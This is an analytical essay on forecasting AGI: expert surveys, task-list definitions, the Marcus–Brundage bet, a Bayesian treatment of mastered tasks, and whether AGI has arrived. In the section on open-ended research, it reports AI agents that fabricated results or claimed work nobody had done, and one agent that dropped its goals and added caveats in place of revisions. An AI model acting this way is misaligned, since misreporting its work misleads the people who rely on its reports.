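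As recently as 2025, experts expected AI to take many years to solve a Millennium Prize problem. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of monthly surveys, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI published its solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

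### Why "all tasks" and "all occupations" got such different dates

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected machines to be able to do all tasks better and more cheaply than people about 70 years before they could do all jobs. The gap was even larger in the two earlier surveys. These forecasts seem inconsistent because every occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do all tasks should be able to do all jobs too.

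Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People may also have thought of jobs as involving more physical work than tasks, or estimated when companies would *adopt* the machines, despite instructions not to. Respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time before they answered the question about all occupations.

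The last explanation seems especially plausible. People can easily think of "every task" as one abstract threshold, but imagining a robot surgeon makes them think of everything that could go wrong. Some of the 2016 answers about jobs were also inconsistent. Respondents who had gone to university in Asia predicted that machines would be able to do every task in 30 years, every occupation in 104 years, and the single occupation of AI researcher in 109 years.

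The survey answers make it hard to say how firmly researchers tied mathematics to AGI. In 2023 they expected machines to prove publishable theorems two years before machines could do all tasks, but 71 years before machines could do all jobs. The first gap suggests that mathematics is nearly the last thing a machine will master, while the second suggests that it is an early step. The dates also depend on the form of the question. When respondents named years for fixed probabilities, the median for all tasks was 17 years away, but when they gave probabilities for fixed years, it was 34.

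Changes in the forecasts over time also suggest that people's dates for particular tasks are only loosely connected to their dates for AGI. Between 2016 and 2019, the forecast for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, according to Zhang and colleagues, while the date for human-level machines hardly moved. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for machines doing all tasks came 13 years closer, but the dates for 32 individual tasks came only one year closer on average. If people had based their AGI dates on their task dates, the two should have moved together.

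Some of this movement may be noise, since mostly different people answered each time. The dates also depend on how the answers are analysed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgment. Grace and colleagues originally reported 2049 for the bestseller, not 2059, from the same 2016 survey. A two-year gap between mathematics and AGI is well within that kind of error.

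### Defining AGI by a list

Forecasting sites need questions that someone can eventually settle, so they often replace "AGI" with a list of tasks. The best-known example is a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about the first "weakly general" AI. A single system must do four things:

- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas;
- beat about three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
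- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play;
- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal.

The system must also be able to explain what it is doing. The median forecast was once October 18, 2025, according to the prediction market page *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* That date passed without a public demonstration of a single system meeting all the conditions.

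Taken one at a time, the tasks look much less difficult. A model had passed the Winograd threshold by 2021, and GPT-4 scored well above the SAT threshold in 2023, though nobody outside OpenAI could check how many SAT exams it had trained on. Specialized programs have explored all the rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, but with far more than 100 hours of practice. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test, but Loebner judges asked harder questions, including Winograd schemas. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Loebner test is the hardest of the four tasks because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the machine fail.

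It is also the only one that tests much generality. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* points out that someone could fine-tune a language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the Atari game. The result would be one system, as the rules require, but it might be worse at everything else. A short list of tasks known in advance is effectively one larger task that developers can practice for.

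A stronger Metaculus question sets harder conditions. According to Longterm Wiki, they include general robotic abilities and a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges deliberately ask hard questions. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that in February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

At the other extreme, some people define AGI by a single task. *2025 in AI predictions* lists an offer by the programmer Victor Taelin to bet up to $100,000 that Taelin's company would have AGI by the end of 2025. Taelin defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as well as Taelin could in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. The company missed the deadline. Within a year, other companies' models could prove theorems that well, but few people thought this alone settled whether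 the models were AGI.

### Gary Marcus's tests

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, has repeatedly tried to make the argument concrete. After Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus offered in June 2022 to bet him that it would not arrive by then (*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, 2022). Musk did not accept.

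Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a bet with Gary Marcus on December 30, 2024. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks, mostly from Marcus's earlier proposals, and leaves out physical ones such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. They agree that doing eight would be "strong evidence" for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

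The tasks may not need ten completely separate systems, but developers can adapt a system to each one, using perhaps a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges have not ruled yet, so the second column below gives the estimated status in December 2026.

| Task | Position |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and twists, and answer questions about it | Likely, though errors over a whole film are hard to rule out |
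| Do the same for a new novel | Very likely |
| Write obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality with no invented facts | Likely, if the model can check sources |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Uncertain: models have mastered ARC-AGI-3's games, but most commercial games are far more complex |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Likely, since software can look up every case |
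| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Models can write that much, but "bug-free" is a very high standard |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Depends heavily on the judges' taste |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | The same |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries | Arguable: the Navier–Stokes result is important enough, but may not count as a new paradigm |
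| Convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check, succeeding on 20 papers out of 20 | Very likely |

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI must do everything else on the list, including writing the bug-free code and making the Nobel-caliber discovery. The outcome may therefore depend more on what "bug-free" or "paradigm-shifting" means than on how general the systems are.

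Brundage also risked $20,000 to win $2,000, a bet that makes financial sense only for someone at least 91% confident of winning. In early 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Marcus and Brundage explain that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and don't indicate how confident Marcus is.

This list has the opposite fault to the one for "weakly general" AI, because it is too hard. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks push the limits of the most proficient people, and no single person could do eight of the ten. A machine as capable as an ordinary educated adult would be AGI by most definitions, yet it would fail, so failure would be poor evidence that AGI had not arrived.

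People have used the list to argue about whether AGI has arrived. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither defined the term, and that Marcus answered Huang by citing the ten tasks.

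### Dating a task too late and tying it to the wrong thing

A forecast that AI will produce publishable mathematics in 2045 and that AGI will follow in 2047 can be wrong about when the mathematics will arrive or about how soon AGI will follow it. Recent scoring exercises give good evidence about the first kind of error but much less about the second.

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, checked 18 months of forecasts against results. One forecast was about FrontierMath, a set of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the model o3 scored 24% in December 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025. In August 2025 Todd predicted that models would score 32% at the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts, and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end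 of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd also underestimated progress in programming. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before that. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

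Todd found that superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Todd thinks part of the error came from forecasters not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and from their predicting a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes very rapid AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. Todd was also probably too optimistic about AI companies' revenue. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by this point.

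That last result matters for the second kind of error because the same people who badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability were about right about its effect on the economy. If mastering hard mathematics had also made AI able to do most other work, its economic effect should have surprised them too, though companies may just be slow to adopt what the models can already do.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* offers more direct evidence that the two kinds of judgment are separate. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate at forecasting 2025 benchmark scores as people who expected them later. They disagreed mainly about what would follow from the scores. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks AI that is very good at programming will speed up AI research and so lead to AGI within a few years. Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI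 company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades.

Lifland's view ties programming to AGI but doesn't claim that a system must itself have general intelligence to master programming. A narrow programming system might lack general intelligence and still help people build a machine that has it. Some of the researchers whose forecast dates for mathematics or AI research were close to their dates for AGI may have had this in mind, but the surveys did not include a question about it.

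The predicted date for publishable mathematics was certainly wrong, but it isn't settled whether the link to AGI was wrong too, because general-purpose models did the work, and only in 2026. For Winograd schemas, Yudkowsky's panel was roughly right about the date, but the link to general intelligence failed on the system reading.

The 2023 respondents expected AGI in 2047, two years after AI mastered mathematics. Counting from 2026, a two-year gap would put AGI in about 2028, while a 2047 arrival would make the gap 21 years. A future survey could test whether people hold more firmly to the gap or the date by asking when they would expect AGI if AI mastered a particular task next year.

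## How much a mastered task should change an estimate of how near AGI is

How much sooner we should expect AGI after a machine masters a task depends partly on how often people have been right that such tasks require general intelligence. The table lists 20 such claims, each with a verdict on the reading that best fits its wording. Some claimants only suggested that a task requires general intelligence or, like Chow on mathematics, accepted it for the sake of argument.

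| Task | Claim | Mastered by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship chess, as a way to uncover the core of human thought | Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958 | Deep Blue, 1997 | Refuted |
| Championship chess, as something only a general intelligence could play | Hofstadter, 1979; Kasparov, 1989 | Deep Blue, 1997 | Refuted |
| Championship Go | The New York Times, 1997 | AlphaGo, 2016 | Refuted |
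| Reading distorted text | Wikipedia, 2022 | Google's digit reader, 2014 | Refuted |
| Predicting text as well as people | Baldrson, 2007 | Small text predictors, by 2022 | Refuted |
| Winograd schemas | Levesque and colleagues, 2012 | Specially trained language models, 2019 | Refuted |
| ARC puzzles, as needing nearly the full human range | Chollet, 2019 | General-purpose models, 2026 | Refuted |
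| ARC puzzles, as needing some general intelligence | ARC Prize | General-purpose models, 2026 | Compatible so far |
| Winograd schemas, as proof that statistical methods are enough for intelligence | Davis, 2015 | Specially trained language models, 2019 | Compatible so far |
| Translating ordinary prose | Wikipedia, 2022, after Bar-Hillel | General-purpose models, 2024 | Compatible so far |
| Interpreting a scene in a picture | Shapiro, 1992 | General-purpose models, 2023 | Compatible so far |
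| Passing as human for five minutes | Turing, 1950 | GPT-4.5, 2025 | Compatible so far |
| First-rate original mathematics | Chow, 2007 | General-purpose models, 2026 | Compatible so far |
| Translating novels well | Bar-Hillel, 1954 | Nothing yet | Open |
| Understanding language completely | Mallery, 1988; Shapiro, 1992 | Nothing yet | Open |
| Predicting text perfectly | Mahoney, 1999 | Nothing yet | Open |
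| A Turing test with no limit on the questions | Yampolskiy, 2012 | Nothing yet | Open |
| Any programming assignment at all | Yampolskiy, 2012 | Nothing yet | Open |
| Writing great novels | Chow, 2007 | No agreed standard | Too vague to score |
| Problem solving | Shapiro, 1992 | No agreed standard | Too vague to score |

That makes seven refuted, six compatible so far, five open and two too vague to score.

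### Why the count is only a rough guide

Machines have mastered the tasks in 13 of the 20 claims, and seven of those 13 claims were wrong. The other six are not proven, because someone could still build a narrow system that masters one of those tasks.

The list probably makes people look worse at judging which tasks require general intelligence than they were. Writers still quote Hofstadter on chess because he was so clearly wrong. If someone said in 1979 that only a general intelligence could run a household, that was a better prediction, but nobody has had a reason to quote it. Counting only mastered tasks also leaves out the claims most likely to be true. If a task does require general intelligence, no machine will master it until general intelligence arrives, so the claim can stay unresolved for decades.

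Few of the claims were precise, and whether several of them were right depends on what "general intelligence" means. If it means the full equivalent of human intelligence, the claims about translation, pictures and conversation were wrong too, because models well short of AGI can handle all three.

The 13 cases are also not independent. Deep Blue settled both chess claims, and general-purpose models, most of them built in much the same way, settled six of the others. It is more accurate to count about half a dozen kinds of machine, each of which settled one or more claims.

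### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate. Written with odds, it is

odds afterwards = odds before × P(mastery if AGI is near) ÷ P(mastery if AGI is not near).

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the task would be mastered if AGI is near, divided by the probability that it would be mastered if AGI isn't near.

Suppose someone starts out 20% confident that AGI is near, meaning within ten years. Their odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. They think that if AGI is near, there is a 95% chance that a machine would have mastered the task by now. They also accept the claim that mastering the task requires general intelligence, so they allow only a 2% chance of mastery if AGI is not near. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5. Once a machine masters the task, they multiply their odds by this ratio and get about 11.9, which is a probability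 of about 92%.

The estimate depends heavily on the chance of mastery without AGI nearby. If they conclude from the record that this chance is 60% rather than 2%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.58 and the odds rise only to 0.40, a probability of about 28%.

The tally can help to set it. Let q be the probability that a claim of this kind is right. If the claim is right, the chance of mastery without AGI nearby is 2%. If it is wrong, suppose that mastery is 95% likely either way and so tells us nothing. Then

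P(mastery if AGI is not near) = 0.02q + 0.95(1 − q).

If we generously count all six "compatible" claims as right, q is 6/13. The formula then gives 52%, and the estimate rises to 31%. If general intelligence means the full human equivalent, the claims about translation, pictures and conversation are wrong and the two ARC claims become one, so q is 2/12. The formula then gives about 80%, and the estimate rises to 23%. The figure of 60% lies between these two results and corresponds to a q of about 38%.

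These results are probably a little too low. The biases in the list suggest that q should be higher. Fast progress in AI also makes both AGI and the mastery of most hard tasks more likely, so mastery is usually some evidence that AGI is near, even when the task doesn't require general intelligence.

If three results are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.58, repeating the calculation for each one would take the estimate from 20% to 50%. But if one new model masters all three tasks, the first success already made the others likely, so they should add much less.

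### From narrow machines to general-purpose models

Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the digit reader, all narrow systems, provide the clearest refutations in the table. General-purpose models may be different. Their scores on unrelated tests tend to rise and fall together, so a new success probably reveals more about their other abilities than Deep Blue's did. If that lowers the 60% to 30%, the estimate rises to 44%. But the record can't show whether 30% is right, because general-purpose models mastered all of their tasks in 2023 or later and nobody has had ten years to see what followed.

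Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warned against overestimating how much a mastered task shows about progress toward AGI. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions, including the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so that any impressive program is a first step toward AGI. People had said this about Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3. Hubert Dreyfus called it the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

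Mitchell also criticized the assumption that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", but Gary Marcus pointed out that charades, which children can play, was much harder for AI. Misleading names also make programs seem more capable than they are. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND", and suggested calling it "G0034" to see whether anyone still believed it understood. By 2021, machines had beaten the human scores on tests with "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" in their titles, and news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were becoming better readers than people. Mitchell's remaining fallacy is the idea that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't depend on having a body.

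The record supports Mitchell on chess and on which tasks are hard, since machines could do advanced mathematics before they could fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant. It gives less support to the point about bodies, at least for conversation and pictures. GPT-3 is a poor example of the first-step fallacy, because the methods behind it led to today's general-purpose models. The monkey comparison depends on climbing never leading to spaceflight. In 2021 nobody knew whether language models had a similar limit, and Mitchell acknowledged that researchers disagreed.

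Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that inferring a general method from a passed test is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because a method that works only for that test might pass it too. A pass therefore can't prove that a method is general, but it can make this more probable, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase. Roitblat also argued that existing kinds of models could not solve problems that need a new insight unless someone had already published the answer. Models have since solved many previously unsolved mathematical problems, which is very strong evidence against this claim.

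### Whether AGI is already here

Some researchers think AGI already exists. Krakauer traces the claim that language models have a form of general intelligence to a paper on GPT-4, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that AGI had arrived. They began with a common definition of AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can ...".

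Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson's article for the University of California. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They think current models have reached the expert tier, and that we can't demand the superhuman one because hardly any people reach it.

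They also argue that we should judge machines as we judge each other. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They write that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They don't think models are disqualified by inventing facts, since people have false memories, or by lacking bodies, since Stephen Hawking's disability did not make him less intelligent. They answer the objection that models need far more examples than children do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level is as good as one who took one year.

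The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments on Daily Nous that how a thing came about is also evidence. A shopper can usually recognize fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after hearing that factories are making convincing fakes. This is a good reply, because the same test score can mean different things for people and programs, as it did in chess. Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but reject the requirement that it have a body because they consider that biased toward humans.

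In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse people who claim AGI has arrived of weakening its definition. They say that AGI originally meant robust performance in a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that high benchmark scores don't establish this. They give the example of pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they had never seen, without being able to reason flexibly about anything else. They also describe a study in which language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but gave confident ratings when people said the evidence was too thin.

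Other critics object to judging intelligence by behavior. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces such judgments to functionalism, a theory that identifies minds by what they do. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that statistical prediction of tokens is enough to explain what language models do, so we don't need to credit them with intelligence. This seems wrong, because knowing how engineers trained a model doesn't tell us which abilities it acquired. The same reasoning would also imply that we needn't credit people with intelligence once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain.

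*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the systems that would produce it. Anyone certain of this gives AGI prior odds of zero, so no number of mastered tasks could raise their estimate.

*Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense but not in another. This view fits the evidence best. Today's models have general intelligence in the sense that they do well at a wide range of unrelated tasks. It is much less clear that they can do *almost all* the mental work people do, because olympiads and exams test only some of it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls such tests "closed worlds", with well-specified problems, and considers success at them probably necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

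### Tasks that a program can grade

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also think standard tests miss something important. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of change will depend more on people and organizations than on what the models can do.

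Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can grade, so developers may be able to build systems that master these tasks long before AGI. That makes such mastery weaker evidence that AGI is near. Mastery of open-ended work would be stronger evidence, because that work is harder to practice in this way.

Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested an AI system on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other was about detecting faults in a type of neural network. The system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 worth of model use to write its own paper on each question, and the original researchers graded the results. It did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the graders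 rejected both.

In both runs, the system gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. It sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and they never accepted one, but it responded mostly by adding caveats. It finished early, with more than half of its budget for model use unspent. A second system, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions.

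Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese-language news report on the experiment, mentions an expert who thought tighter controls in the software around the model would fix some of the problems. But two larger or more objective tests point the same way:

- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists at US national laboratories for unpublished ideas that followed from their own work, with conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they claimed work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.
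- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, challenged models to invent a training technique as good as one in a paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

Some evidence points the other way. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, though they mostly failed to choose better questions. Designing a study is not an easily checked task, so the divide may fall between different parts of research rather than between research and other work. The experiments also don't show whether the gap is growing, as Kapoor and colleagues believe it is, because each measured it only once.

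### The AI effect, and when a changed criterion is fair

Defenders of AI often complain of the AI effect, in which critics discount whatever machines have just learned to do. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as a recurring pattern in AI research, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that people often regard a system as "just computation" once they understand it. The effect can be strong enough that people in a field forget what it once included. Roth (2026), in *AI research is dead, long live AI*, was surprised to learn that programs for finding efficient routes had once been part of AI research.

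People also make the opposite mistake. Early users of ELIZA, a simple program, thought it understood them. People now call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

Changing the criterion is sometimes fair, and people were right to drop chess as a test after Deep Blue won. It is hard to tell a correction from an excuse, but a change is more likely to be a correction when people admit that the old criterion was wrong and explain why, as Kocijan and colleagues did for Winograd schemas. They should then also be less confident in their other criteria. Hofstadter's change was part correction and part excuse, because he admitted his mistake about chess but moved straight on to music and literature as tests.

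A fair criterion must also be one that people can meet, so Chen and colleagues are right to reject the demand for revolutionary discoveries.

Finally, critics should say in advance what would satisfy them. Chollet did this in a December 2024 statement, reprinted in *ARC Prize 2025*, which said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. This gives his foundation a principled reason to replace a benchmark once machines have mastered it. But we can only observe that designers have stopped finding such tasks, not that creating them is impossible. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the benchmark's designers keep substantial control over how it is designed and revised, and that a definition built around one kind of puzzle may measure only skill at that kind of puzzle.

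Criteria for general intelligence can also be loosened, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of allowing this. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a point if high test scores have replaced the ability to cope with new situations as the criterion. But they also dismissed some early AI proofs as recombinations of existing techniques, though most human proofs are too, and didn't say what kind of proof would count.

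### What would make a mastered task more informative

Mastery of a task is stronger evidence that AGI is near when it would be unlikely otherwise. If the chance of mastering the task without AGI being near were 20% instead of 60%, the same success would raise the estimated probability that AGI is near from 20% to 54%.

Novel tasks help because a model can't have memorized the answers. Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished research questions for this reason, and other researchers can repeat the method with new papers as stronger models appear.

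It also matters how much the developers prepared the system for the task. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how ARC contestants tuned their programs' built-in knowledge to the test and in some cases submitted hundreds of entries to probe it. It proposes testing a system in many different simulated worlds, where it might have to build a shelter for astronauts on Mars or cope with a universe unlike ours. Practicing for all of these worlds would be much harder than practicing for any one of them. For a result to be convincing, the company would also have to disclose what it trained its model on.

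A success by a general-purpose model is more impressive if small, specialized systems have already failed at the task. But those failures matter much only if people seriously tried to build such systems, as prize money led them to do for the ARC puzzles but not for explaining funny photographs. A prize for the best specialized system at a new task would make a general-purpose model's later success easier to interpret.

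The criteria should be fixed before anyone sees a result, as they were for Welleck's scientists. Forecasters can likewise write down beforehand how likely they think mastery is if AGI is near and how likely if it isn't. Those two probabilities determine how much the result should change their estimate, and they are too easy to adjust once the result is known.
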